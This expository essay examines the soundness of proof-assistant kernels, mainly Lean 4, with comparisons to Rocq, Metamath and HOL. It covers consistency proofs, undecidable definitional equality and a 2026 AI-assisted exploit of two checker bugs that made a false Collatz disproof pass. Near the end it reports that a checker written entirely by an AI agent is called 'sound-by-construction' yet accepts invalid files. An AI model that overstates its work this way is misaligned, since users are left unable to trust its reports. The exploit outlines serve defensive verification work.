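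Together the three axioms imply the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false. Choice alone isn't enough. *Global Choice without Excluded Middle in Dependent Type Theory* (2026) constructs a model of dependent type theory with a choice operator where excluded middle fails.

### A model made of sets

Carneiro proved consistency by translating the whole theory into set theory. Bresolin and Mamino summarise the translation in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. Each type becomes a set, and each term becomes an element of its type's set. A false proposition becomes the empty set, and a true one becomes a set with a single fixed element •. Every proof becomes •, so proof irrelevance holds automatically. Definitionally equal terms become the same object.

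One then checks that each rule preserves this pattern. For application, if `f` becomes a function from the set A to the set B, and `a` becomes an element of A, then `f a` becomes an element of B. So any term that the rules allow becomes an element of the set for its type. Since `False` becomes the empty set, and a proof of `False` would have to become an element of it, no such proof exists.

The universes require the strongest assumptions. A universe has to contain the type of functions between any two of its members, and the corresponding type for families of its members. A set closed in this way needs a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an uncountable size that one can't reach from below by taking power sets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. If ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, it can't prove that such a cardinal exists. Lean has infinitely many universes,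 but a single proof uses only finitely many of them. Carneiro therefore adds to ZFC, for each natural number n, an axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. This is a mild assumption by the standards of set theory.

A weaker assumption wouldn't be enough, because the translation also works in reverse. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to build set theory inside type theory, using an inductive type whose single constructor takes a type A and a function from A to sets, and returns the set of that function's values. With enough universes, these objects satisfy ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, for any n. So Lean's theory is consistent if and only if ZFC with Carneiro's extra axioms is. Some of this strength doesn't depend on the axiom of choice. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) derives the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without choice, from type theory and excluded middle.

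### What the 2019 proof leaves open

The thesis describes Lean 3, whose elaborator translated nested inductive types into simpler ones before passing them to the kernel. Lean 4 moved that translation into the kernel and added the rule that equates structures with equal fields. Carneiro writes that his proof is therefore "no longer directly applicable", though later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

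When Mac (2021) asked on Lean's chat server about a rejected definition, in *Inductive Bug with Array + Prop*, Carneiro replied that he was fairly confident the theory still held after the changes, because the kernel now performs essentially the same simulation as Lean 3 did. *Global Choice without Excluded Middle* argues similarly that nested types reduce to types that refer to each other, and that in the finitely branching case those reduce to a well-understood kind of tree. It says this should work for most nested types but doesn't prove it.

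The definition that Mac asked about shows how a convenient feature can change the logic. Mac wanted a type of trees in which every node holds an array of at least two subtrees. Lean rejected it because the kernel, while checking a nested type, replaces "array of trees" with a temporary type that has no length. Carneiro thought that accepting such definitions in general would be as strong as letting users define a type and a function on it simultaneously. That would need much larger infinities than inaccessible cardinals, probably *Mahlo cardinals*. He said he would be very uncomfortable with such a change unless someone updated the consistency proof first. Another participant, Reid Barton, thought a simple restriction would avoid the extra strength. Without a written theory, neither of them could have raised the question, because the change would have looked like a minor improvement for users.

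The original argument also exists only on paper. One of its central results is *unique typing*: if a term has two types, they are definitionally equal. Some of the kernel's shortcuts depend on this result. In his machine-readable version of the theory, Carneiro lists such results as conjectures until he has formalized the proofs. He says the argument is so delicate that he can't be confident the informal proof has no errors left. That version also lacks the conditions that an inductive type's equations must satisfy, and he calls adding them the largest remaining piece of theoretical work. As late as January 2026, the abstract of a talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), described Lean's metatheory as "not yet completely understood".

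So the consistency of Lean 4's exact logic currently rests on a careful informal proof for most of it and on expert opinion for the rest. I don't think the evidence justifies serious doubt.

### Which theorems Lean and set theory share

A consistent theory can still prove false statements. If ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", even though that axiom is false. So knowing that Lean's theory is consistent if set theory is doesn't give a mathematician enough reason to believe what Lean proves.

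Bresolin and Mamino illustrate the problem by imagining a mathematician who receives a Lean proof of a statement equivalent to this one:

```
∀ n : Nat, ∃ k : Nat, ∀ x y : Nat,
  (x+2) * (y+2) ≠ n+k  ∧  (x+2) * (y+2) ≠ n+k+2
```

It means that for every natural number n, there is a natural number k such that neither n+k nor n+k+2 is a product of two numbers greater than 1. This is the twin prime conjecture. Should someone who accepts ZFC and the inaccessible cardinals now believe the conjecture?

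Their theorem, which they presented at the 2026 International Congress on Mathematical Software, shows that the answer is yes. Lean proves a sentence of *second-order arithmetic* exactly when ZFC with Carneiro's extra axioms proves it. Second-order arithmetic is a language for statements about all natural numbers and all sets of natural numbers. It can also express statements about real numbers, because a set of natural numbers can encode a real number, but it can't express statements about all functions from the reals to the reals.

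To turn a set-theoretic proof into a Lean proof, Bresolin and Mamino carry it out in Werner's model and show that the model's numbers match Lean's own `Nat`. To go the other way, they translate the Lean proof into Carneiro's sets and check that `Nat`, with its addition and multiplication, becomes a copy of the ordinary natural numbers. The matching requires care because Lean can also construct a model of ZFC in which "ZFC is inconsistent" holds, and the objects that serve as numbers there don't behave like `Nat`.

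They formalized the first direction in Lean. The second direction matters more to someone who has a Lean proof, but it is still only on paper. It uses the inductive types of the 2019 thesis, so it has the same gap for nested types. They suggest formalizing it in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory. In principle, a program could then translate Lean proofs about arithmetic into set-theoretic proofs that a quite different system could check.

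By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and its axioms can be listed mechanically. So if Lean's theory is consistent, nobody can prove that in Lean using only the standard axioms. Such a proof wouldn't be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent. A consistency proof always has to assume something that the theory itself can't prove.

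This is also why the extra axioms have to be a list rather than a single axiom. If one axiom said that infinitely many inaccessible cardinals exist, Carneiro's construction could cover all the universes at once and so prove Lean's theory consistent. The consistency of Lean's theory is a statement of arithmetic that Lean can't prove, so the two theories would no longer agree on arithmetic.

Despite Gödel's theorem, Lean can prove that the part of its theory that uses only the first few universes is consistent. It can also prove that a program follows the written rules.

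### Why a checker accepts less than the rules allow

Even a flawless checker doesn't accept everything that the written rules permit. The cause is definitional equality, and `Acc`, short for "accessible", gives the standard example. A number is accessible if every smaller number is accessible:

```
inductive Acc (r : α → α → Prop) : α → Prop where
  | intro (x : α) (h : ∀ y, r y x → Acc r y) : Acc r x
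```

Lean uses proofs of accessibility (`Acc`) to define recursive functions whose arguments shrink less obviously than from `succ n` to `n`. The recursor removes one constructor from the proof that `x` is accessible and moves to a smaller `y`. It can produce data because `Acc` has a single constructor of the permitted kind.

The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "corner-cases/alg-conv-trans-acc"* uses a function f that takes a number and a proof that the number is accessible. Let a be a variable that stands for some proof that 1 is accessible, and h a proof that 0 < 1. In outline, the test involves three expressions:

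```
A:  f 1 a
B:  f 1 (Acc.intro 1 (fun _ => Acc.inv a))
C:  f 0 (Acc.inv a h)
```

`Acc.inv a` extracts from a the fact that smaller numbers are accessible, and B wraps that fact in a constructor again.

- A and B are definitionally equal. They differ only in their second argument, and both versions of it prove that 1 is accessible, so proof irrelevance applies. The kernel accepts this.
- B and C are definitionally equal. The proof in B starts with a constructor, so the recursor can strip it and move from 1 to 0. The kernel accepts this too.
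- A and C should then be equal, since the written rules let one chain equalities together. The kernel rejects this.

When the kernel compares A with C, A can't compute any further, because a is a variable and has no constructor to strip. To succeed, the kernel would have to construct B by choosing, from all the proofs that 1 is accessible, one that starts with a constructor. It can't wrap every such proof in a constructor, because each step would make the term larger and the process would never end. Of the 36 checkers on the test's page, 34 rejected the composed step, one ran out of time and one declined the test.

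No algorithm can decide every case of definitional equality under the written rules. A proof by contradiction may start from a false assumption, for instance that counting upwards from 0 must eventually stop. Under that assumption, the recursor for `Acc` can define a function that runs a given computer program step by step and returns 0 when the program halts. Proof irrelevance always supplies another constructor for the recursor to strip, so by the written rules the function's value is definitionally equal to 0 exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that decided definitional equality would therefore decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible. A practical checker has to get some cases wrong, and it is safe if its only errors are rejections of valid steps.

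Users lose little by this, because the equality stated in theorems is still transitive. An author can prove A = B and B = C separately and combine them to get A = C, because the proof term then contains B and the kernel doesn't have to find it.

Because of this gap, the kernel can accept a term but reject the result of computing it by one step. A type annotation inside the term can supply B, so that the kernel compares A with B and B with C but never A with C. Applying the function in the term to its argument removes the annotation. The kernel then has to compare A with C directly, and in the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "corner-cases/subject-reduction-reduct"* it rejects the result. Quotients of propositions cause similar failures, as the Arena's *Test "corner-cases/alg-conv-trans-quot"* shows.

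### Where the specification gives no answer

The Lean Kernel Arena includes these cases among its 30 tests with no expected outcome. These tests cover corner cases that are not known to affect soundness and rarely come up in practice, so a checker may accept or reject them without penalty. In late November 2026, the official kernel and nanoda gave different verdicts on five of the 30.

Two of the five are in effect the same question, which the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "corner-cases/proj-maybe-prop"* explains. It declares a structure `MaybeProp` in the universe `Sort u`, where u can be any level. If u is 0, the structure is a proposition, and otherwise it is data. The question is whether a proof may extract the structure's first field. The recursor for `MaybeProp` can produce only proofs, which suggests that it may not, and nanoda and Carneiro's checker both reject the extraction. The official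 kernel allows it. This is safe because the size test on inductive types guarantees that whenever the structure is a proposition, its field is one too, so no data can be extracted from a proof. Lean's elaborator won't declare such a structure. Both answers are reasonable, and no document specifies which is correct.

The official kernel rejects two more of the five, both involving `imax`, and nanoda accepts them. Carneiro's rules treat two universe levels as equal if they agree for all values of their variables, so on these tests nanoda may follow the written theory more closely than the official kernel.

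The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "large-elim-prop-bool"* contains a file that every checker must reject. The file assigns the recursor of a data type to a proposition with two constructors, which leads to a proof of `False`, just as it would for "p or q". A checker that accepts this file is therefore unsound. By contrast, if two checkers disagree about `MaybeProp`, it follows only that one of them accepts some proofs that the other doesn't.

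People judge which of the two kinds a test belongs to, and that judgment has changed in at least one case. In an earlier version of the Arena, *Test "undecidability/alg-conv-trans-acc-right"* required checkers to accept the step from B to C, but it now has no expected outcome. A test could also gain an expected outcome if someone found a way to use a harmless-looking difference to prove `False`.

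An author who wants to write a Lean checker today has to piece the specification together from several places:

- Carneiro's thesis gives the rules for Lean 3, and his Lean4Lean project gives a machine-readable version that still lacks the conditions for inductive types.
- Bailey's guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes in prose and pseudocode what a kernel does. Its chapter *Definitional equality* covers the comparison that kernels actually perform, not the ideal relation. To compare two applications, for example, a kernel compares the functions and then the arguments.
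- A separate document defines the file format for exported proofs.
- The Arena, which Breitner runs, supplies test files with expected verdicts.
- The official kernel settles whatever remains. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, decides what goes into it.

In February 2026 Breitner wrote that "the specification for external checkers is not clear", and asked whether it was simply the official kernel, including its strange corner cases.

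Rocq's theory is better documented than Lean's. Its reference manual states the typing rules, including those for inductive types, and a project called MetaRocq has formalized much of the theory in Rocq itself. Rocq also avoids the problem with `Acc` because it doesn't treat two proofs of an ordinary proposition as definitionally equal, so the step from A to B isn't available. As a result, users sometimes have to prove by hand that a choice of proof makes no difference. Carneiro says Lean's theory is harder to formalize than Rocq's partly because its typing is undecidable and its computations may never end. Despite its better documented theory, Rocq's kernel has had soundness bugs, which Carneiro describes as periodic news.

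## Soundness bugs in kernels

A kernel can accept a proof of `False` because its rules are inconsistent or because its code implements consistent rules incorrectly. Most published soundness bugs are coding errors. In July 2026, one such error let Lean's kernel accept a false refutation of a famous conjecture.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. It has been open for nearly a century.

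On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, containing a purported disproof of the conjecture. The file contained no `sorry`, and its axiom report was empty. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust.

Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in the kernel, reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), the developers pushed a fix within an hour, and Breitner reviewed and improved it. Lean's release notes date version 4.32.2, which contains the fix, to the same day, 28 July.

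*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), a security advisory, describes a self-contained demonstration that proves 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0 without a warning from any of Lean's built-in safeguards. The demonstration runs with the strictest kernel setting and depends on no axioms, and Lean's own tool for replaying finished proofs accepts it.

### An argument that vanishes before the check

The bug was in the treatment of nested inductive types, where the new type appears inside another type. A simplified version starts with a box that may hold something and has a label:

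```
inductive Box (α : Type) (label : Bool) where
  | empty : Box α label
  | full (x : α) : Box α label
```

`Bool` is the type with the two elements `true` and `false`. The label is part of the type, but neither constructor stores anything that mentions it. Programmers call this a *phantom parameter*. Now someone declares a type E whose elements each hold a box of E's:

```
inductive E where
  | mk (x : Box E junk) : E
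```

Here `junk` should be a `Bool`. As with trees and lists of trees, the kernel creates a temporary type for boxes of E's and checks the pair:

```
inductive E where
  | mk (x : BoxE) : E
inductive BoxE where
  | empty : BoxE
  | full (x : E) : BoxE
```

Both types pass the kernel's checks, so the kernel translates `BoxE` back to `Box E junk` and adds the result to its environment. But `junk` doesn't appear in either type, so the kernel never checks that it is a `Bool`, or even that it is well-typed.

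The written rules don't allow this. Under the application rule, a function or type can take an argument only if the argument has the right type, and the kernel skipped that check in this one place. The postmortem therefore calls it an implementation bug rather than a flaw in Lean's theory. The fix type-checks the arguments that the translation drops.

An ordinary definition can't trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks `junk` first and reports an error. The exploit needs a metaprogram that builds the declaration and sends it directly to the kernel. But the kernel is supposed to be safe no matter what code sends it declarations.

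Kumar's file used a malformed *projection* in place of `junk`. A projection is the built-in operation that extracts a field from a structure. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the file has two unrelated structures, C and W, and the projection treats an element of W as an element of C. The file hides this with a *hash collision*. A hash is a fixed-size number that a program computes from a term to compare terms quickly. Different terms occasionally get the same hash, and the file includes two constants padded so that their hashes collide. Brossard writes that the type the kernel assigns then no longer fits what the term means. That is enough to prove anything, because a proof is a term whose type is the theorem.

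### Why nanoda accepted the same file

Nanoda didn't have this bug, since it checked the argument that the official kernel skipped. But that check had an unrelated fault. It didn't verify that the structure named in a projection was the one the value belonged to, so Nanoda accepted the malformed projection.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's file passed only a version of nanoda that was about a week old. Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code.

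The file therefore depended on two different bugs in two programs, and it put a single bad term where both applied. The second bug had just become public. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner hypothesizes that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available, which would explain why several turned up at once. The two explanations are compatible. Someone found a different kernel bug with a model's help the same week, which gives Breitner's hypothesis some support but doesn't show how this file came about.

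Lean's release notes say that the bug "can be exploited even when using comparator", the tool the developers recommend for untrusted proofs. The notes also advise anyone who handles malicious proofs to update nanoda along with Lean.

Paulson, a long-standing critic of large kernels, responded with *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog, Machine Logic. He wrote that he wasn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find a monstrous new one tomorrow. His question is fair, because HOL Light builds inductive types outside its kernel, where a similar mistake would normally just make a proof fail.

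### A bug that needs hostile code inside Lean

Patrick Hulin found the other July bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The fix came out in Lean 4.32.1 on 22 July, three days before Kumar published his file.

When the kernel checks a function `fun (x : A) => t`, it replaces `x` with a temporary *free variable* and records that this variable has type `A`. It did this with `p`, `q` and `h` in the proof that "p and q" implies "q and p". Free variables are meant to exist only during a check, so a finished declaration must not contain any. Otherwise a proof could use a free variable recorded as a proof of `False`, which is an assumption that appears nowhere in the statement.

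The kernel enforced this for definitions and theorems. It forgot to do so for *opaque* declarations, whose values it never unfolds.

To exploit the gap, a metaprogram has to run in the same process as the kernel and pass it a term with a stray variable. According to Lean's notes for 4.32.1, a malicious metaprogram in that position already has more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted, so the bug gave attackers no new capability. Comparator is unaffected because it has a separate process check the proof from a file exported by Lean, and the exploit doesn't survive the export. The phantom-parameter bug was more serious because its bad declaration did survive export.

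### What the developers found next

After the Collatz episode, the developers went through the kernel looking for similar gaps. Lean's notes for 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve kernel changes, including the two fixes above. Six of them deal with known or possible soundness problems:

| Fault | Developers' verdict | Affects comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments to phantom parameters | Soundness bug | Yes |
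| Failure to recognise some universe levels that can equal `Prop` | Soundness bug | Yes |
| Free variables in opaque declarations | Soundness bug | No |
| User-chosen names that clash with the kernel's temporary types | Soundness bug | No |
| A fault in the module system | Soundness issue | No |
| Other missing checks for free variables | Possible soundness issue | No |

The other six make the kernel more robust or fix faults that aren't known to threaten soundness.

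The bug with universe levels undermines the rule that the recursor for a proposition can usually produce only proofs. To apply this rule, the kernel has to detect that a type is a proposition, however its universe is written. For example, `Sort (imax 1 0)` is `Prop`, because `imax m n` is 0 whenever `n` is 0. If the kernel fails to detect this, it may treat a proposition as ordinary data and give it a recursor that is too powerful.

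Version 4.33.0 still accepted a proof of `False`. The Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes the cause, which involves the gap in definitional equality that `Acc` produces. The kernel accepts that A equals B and that B equals C but rejects the valid claim that A equals C, an error that is normally harmless.

To save work, however, the kernel stored the equalities it had established by putting equal terms in the same group. Once it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, all three were in one group, and looking up A and C there gave "equal", which is correct under the written rules. But the kernel checked the groups only when the two terms it was comparing had the same hash. Its result for A and C could therefore depend on the hash of the larger term that contained them.

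The test file makes the kernel ask this question twice while it declares an inductive type, and get two answers.

1. The kernel works out what each case of the recursor should take. The hashes collide, the comparison succeeds, and one constructor turns out to store an element of the new type. Its case therefore expects an *induction hypothesis*, the result for that smaller element.
2. The kernel works out the recursor's computation rules. This time the hashes differ, the comparison fails, and the constructor no longer seems to store an element of the new type. The rule therefore leaves the induction hypothesis out.

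For the natural numbers, this would be like having a successor case that expects both n and the result for n, but a computation rule that supplies only n. In the test file, the next argument takes the place of the missing one. This produces a proposition that computes to `Bool`. By proof irrelevance, all elements of a proposition are equal, but `true` and `false` are different, so `False` follows.

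Type-checking the generated recursor would probably have exposed the missing argument, but the kernel didn't do this, as Adjedj had pointed out in 2024. The developers fixed the bug by replacing the store of equalities with one that a hash collision can't influence. Exporting the proof and replaying it in an affected kernel didn't reveal the bug, because the kernel built the same faulty recursor. Nanoda, which constructs recursors with its own code, rejects the file.

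Adjedj also noticed that the Collatz fix didn't cover cases where the dropped argument is well typed but refers to the new type with the wrong parameters. According to the Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, nobody has derived `False` from his example. Lean's notes for the 4.34.0 release candidate nonetheless list a change that rejects such declarations.

Most of these faults involve inductive types, universe levels or the kernel's own bookkeeping. None involves the application rule or the unfolding of definitions, which every proof uses constantly. External checkers have had faults in the same area. The Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* has a file that gives the natural numbers a false computation rule. The test catches any checker that mistakenly compares the file's rules with themselves instead of with rules it has derived itself.

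### Rocq's list of critical bugs

Rocq has a longer record. Its developers publish a list of critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0. The copy of Coq's *critical-bugs.md* that comes with version 8.20 covers about twenty years and lists 49 fixed bugs, or between two and three a year, and six unfixed ones.

The largest group by far, 19 of the 49 bugs, concerns *conversion machines*, the code that decides whether two terms compute to the same result. Rocq has three. One works directly on terms, another translates them into bytecode, and the third compiles them to native machine code. The last two exist only to save time, and 17 of the 19 bugs involve at least one of them.

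Some of these bugs are ordinary programming errors. The bytecode machine confused constructors if a type had more than 256 of them. The native compiler, which translates Rocq names into names that the programming language OCaml accepts, gave `α` and `__U03b1_` the same name, and people could use this to prove that true equals false. On 32-bit computers, long multiplication gave wrong results.

Another seven of the fixed bugs concern universes, and five concern *modules*, which package definitions for reuse. Six more arose because library axioms conflicted with the logic or with its built-in arithmetic. These six are closer to faults in the rules than in the code. For instance, the excluded middle and the axiom of choice were incompatible with a rule that let some propositions produce data.

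Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, doesn't contain the faster machines, and according to the list, 16 of the 19 conversion bugs never affected it. Lean keeps compiled evaluation out of its kernel, though native evaluation causes problems elsewhere. Two of the six unfixed bugs on the list make Rocq's axiom report leave out unsafe settings that a proof used.

More recent Rocq bugs often involve the *guard checker*. Rocq's kernel, unlike Lean's, accepts recursive functions directly and uses the guard checker to make sure that each recursive call works on a smaller argument. If it wrongly accepts a function that never ends, it is usually easy to derive a contradiction.

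Rocq's release notes for version 9.1, from September 2025, describe three such inconsistencies. In one, the guard checker did not check some of a function's arguments for bad recursive calls. Version 9.2, from March 2026, corrected the guard checker's treatment of functions defined inside other recursive functions. VulnCheck, a security company that catalogues software flaws, describes a bug fixed in that version that allowed a natural number n equal to n + 1, from which `False` follows. Another bug in VulnCheck's catalogue allowed a type definitionally equal to its own negation, which leads to a contradiction much as `Bad` does. Neither proof of `False` needs any axioms.

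In August 2026 people began to register these bugs as CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of software security flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) describes a guard-checker bug that was still present in version 9.2.0. It concerns functions that use an equation between two types to rewrite their argument. In another bug, the kernel no longer had a correct record of whether it was checking universes after a module closed. VulnCheck described this bug as having no fix. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) shows that the Linux distribution Fedora closed its report on it in October, with Rocq 9.3.0.

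The number of known bugs in a kernel partly depends on how many people use the system, how many read its source code and how carefully its developers keep records, so Rocq's longer list doesn't prove that its kernel is worse than the others. The kinds of bug on the list are more informative than the total. Most of them involve fast evaluation, universes, modules or termination checks.

### Does a small checker avoid the problem?

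Metamath has none of those features. If complexity were the only source of soundness bugs, Metamath should have almost none.

In *A curious bug in metamath-exe verification*, House (2025) posted a 224-byte file that made Metamath's original checking program accept a proof of an arbitrary formula. Metamath proofs can be written in a compressed form, where strings of letters stand for numbers that refer to earlier steps or theorems. House's proof contains a string that stands for a number too large for the memory the program sets aside for it. The program, written in C, didn't check for this, so it followed the wrong reference and reported no errors.

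The bug was not in the logic. A verifier written in Python rejects such tricks because Python's integers have no size limit, and another, metamath-knife, explicitly checks the size. A fourth program, mmj2, also lacks the check, but at worst it makes an incomplete proof look complete. The original program had had such a problem before. *Strange behaviour of Metamath* (Gino, 2022) showed its verification command accepting a proof that its own proof editor rejected.

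That program includes an editor and other tools, so it is much larger than a bare checker. But small programs have faults too. In the Metamath discussion *Codex wrote an MM verifier in Go pretty easily*, a reader reviewed a verifier that OpenAI's coding agent had written. It let a proof cite the statement it was meant to prove, so anyone could prove any statement. It also let an expression of one kind replace a variable of another kind. The missing checks take only a few lines, and the program was short partly because it left them out.

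The HOL family has a similar history. In a mailing-list discussion with Matthias Schmalz, another contributor said that most HOL systems, and perhaps all, had at some stage contained errors in operations such as substitution. For example, replacing x with y in "there is a y different from x" gives "there is a y different from y", which is false. A kernel has to rename the inner y first, and it is easy to miss a case.

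A small checker can still be wrong, but it is small enough for a determined reader to find its faults and for several people to write their own versions. House's bug led him to recommend checking a file with several separate implementations.

### Accidents and searches

Rocq's list rates many of its bugs by how likely someone is to trigger them by chance, from "unrealistic" to "systematic". The bug in 32-bit multiplication could corrupt the work of anyone who used large numbers on a 32-bit computer. Enrico Tassi found one of the module bugs when he ran coqchk on an existing mathematical library, and according to the list, people could have triggered it by accident. Many others need a specially written plugin or a file made by hand to trigger them.

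For decades this distinction made soundness bugs seem a minor worry. In the discussion with Schmalz, Paulson said he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, though he had seen many pieces spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. Carneiro (2018), in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, recalled a popular attitude that users should take care not to exploit known loopholes in HOL Light. That attitude works for people who want to know whether their theorem is true.

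Kumar's file could not have arisen by that kind of accident. A person or a model has to search for such a combination of steps, because an honest mathematician has no reason to bypass the elaborator, take a field of one structure from an element of another, or pad two constants until their hashes collide.

The absence of reported bugs is weak evidence that a kernel is sound until someone has searched for them. Brossard lists every Lean 4 release up to 4.31.0 as vulnerable to the phantom-parameter bug, and the Arena's results show that version 4.28.0 also accepts the file with the faulty recursor. Both bugs were therefore in released versions before anyone reported them. Current releases may contain others, though each fix removes a known way to get an invalid proof accepted.

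AI models also help people repair the software. Hulin's discovery led to a fix before anyone is known to have used the bug. The security company Trail of Bits found a fault in one of Lean's string functions while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. Its *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses that fault, rather than a kernel bug, to construct a spurious proof. Carneiro reports that work to prove the checker Lean4Lean correct also exposed a soundness bug, which was then fixed.

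After the Collatz episode, de Moura commented that "This is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting kernel bugs. The Lean FRO announced that it would fund more hardening and testing, and more independently written kernels and checkers.

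## Re-checking with independently written programs

Lean stores the complete proof term, so a program that shares no code with Lean can check the proof again. In May 2025 Jason Rute suggested in the Zulip Chat Archive that "extra paranoid users" could run several such programs on AI-generated proofs. Comparator can already run one of them, nanoda, alongside the official kernel, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. A second check is most useful if the two programs have different bugs.

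### Replay and export

The simplest way to re-check a finished proof is *replay*. Lean's leanchecker program starts a separate process, reads the compiled declarations from disk and passes each one to the kernel. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), which proves facts about programs on the Ethereum blockchain, describes such a replay. Replay catches theorems that a metaprogram added to the environment without a check, but it uses the same kernel, so any kernel bug affects the replay too. In that project, the replay also did not re-check the imported libraries, including Mathlib.

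*Export* goes further by having someone else's checker read the theorem from a text file. A program called lean4export writes the file, which includes everything the theorem depends on. *Export format*, a chapter of Bailey's guide, calls this "a complete exit from the Lean ecosystem".

The file is a long numbered list. Every name and every piece of every term has its own entry, and later entries refer to earlier ones by number. Reservoir's *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4* gives an example in an older version of the format:

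```
1 #NS 0 Prod
0 #EV 0
1 #EJ 1 1 0
```

The first line creates name 1 by adding "Prod" to name 0, the empty name. `Prod` is Lean's type of pairs. The second line creates expression 0, a variable. Variables have numbers instead of names, and 0 means the variable that the nearest enclosing function introduces. The third line creates expression 1, which extracts field 1 from expression 0. Field numbers start at 0, so field 1 is the second half of a pair.

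Export files can get long. In the chat thread where Breitner presented the Lean Kernel Arena, James Hanson gave the example of the theorem that n + succ m = succ (n + m), whose export has 572 lines, including the definitions it needs. The export of all of Mathlib has 112.1 million lines and takes up 5.9 GB, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*.

The older format separated the parts of a line with spaces, so lean4export couldn't write a name that contained a space. By December 2025 Mathlib had such names, as Bailey reported in the Zulip Chat Archive. The current format uses JSON, a common data notation that marks where each piece of text begins and ends.

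Users don't have to trust lean4export. If it garbled a proof, the checker would almost certainly reject the result. If it garbled the statement, the checker might accept a different theorem, so Bailey's guide recommends that the checker print a readable version of what it has checked. The user then has to trust the code that reads the file and the code that prints the statement. As Snir Broshi pointed out in Breitner's thread, the parser arguably belongs to the trusted base because it could change the meaning of a theorem.

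### What a checker should work out for itself

The official kernel computed some of the file's contents. For an inductive type, the file lists the constructors, along with the recursor and its computation rules, which the kernel generated. A checker that copied the recursor and rules would repeat any mistake in them, whether it came from the kernel or from someone editing the file. The checker should therefore generate them again from the constructors and compare the results with the file. It should also recompute and compare simple counts, such as the number of fields in a constructor.

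A less obvious case is a mark that labels some recursors as *K-like*. The proposition a = a has one constructor, `Eq.refl`, which stores nothing, and proof irrelevance makes all its proofs equal. A kernel can therefore let the recursor for equations compute on any proof of a = a, even a variable, as if it were `Eq.refl`. This doesn't hold for natural numbers, because `zero` and `succ zero` are different. If a file marked `Nat.rec` as K-like and a checker relied on the mark, the checker might compute with an unknown number as if its constructor were known. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a checker that re-derives both this mark and the computation rules.

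Other fields are harmless even if they are wrong. For example, the file gives each definition's height, which a kernel uses to decide which definition to unfold first. A wrong height can slow the kernel down, but it can't make the kernel accept unequal terms as equal.

Export doesn't help with computations that happened outside the kernel. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) depends on *native evaluation*, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result. The computation took about 478,000 processor-hours. An independent checker can re-check the surrounding proofs, but not the evaluations. As a partial substitute, the researchers selected 744 batches, about one percent of the total, to run again in Lean's interpreter, which doesn't use the same compiled library. The interpreter was 45 to 200 times slower, so they re-checked only 382 of them, mostly the smaller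 ones.

### Where the checkers come from

The number of checkers overstates how many separate opinions a user can get, because some checkers descend from others.

Bailey's nanoda, an independent implementation, checks Mathlib in about half the time the official kernel needs. In Breitner's thread, Bailey attributes this speed to nanoda having only one job, which allows simpler data structures and memory management.

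Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a port of the official kernel, which is why it shared the phantom-parameter bug. Its page in the Lean Kernel Arena carries a warning that it is "not really an independent implementation". One reason Carneiro wrote it in Lean was to make it possible to prove theorems about the checker.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes a copy of nanoda that handles variables differently. Nanobruijn keeps the numbered variables of the export file and adjusts the numbers when needed, instead of creating temporary free variables. Sonanoda, the variant that skips some comparisons between proofs, is also a copy of nanoda.

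Other authors started from scratch. Kiota is described as "Not a nanoda fork". Julian Berman and Aaron Hill are writing rpylean in a form of Python, and had rewritten its parser four times by February 2026. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* describes a checker that runs on the Ethereum Virtual Machine so that anyone could repeat a check on a blockchain. The program exceeds the main network's current size limit.

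An AI agent wrote at least one checker in full. Paulo Matos designed a programming language called Vow for AI agents, and tested it by having Anthropic's Claude Code write a Lean kernel in it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the work as "100% agentic". The Arena's results show that the checker accepts two files it should reject, which contradicts the description's claim that it is "sound-by-construction on what it accepts".

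### What the Arena measures

Breitner opened the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 to test checkers on the same files. It had five checkers in February. On 28 November it listed 36 entries, though some were versions of the same program. The entries were written in 14 languages, including COBOL, Fortran and TeX, the typesetting language.

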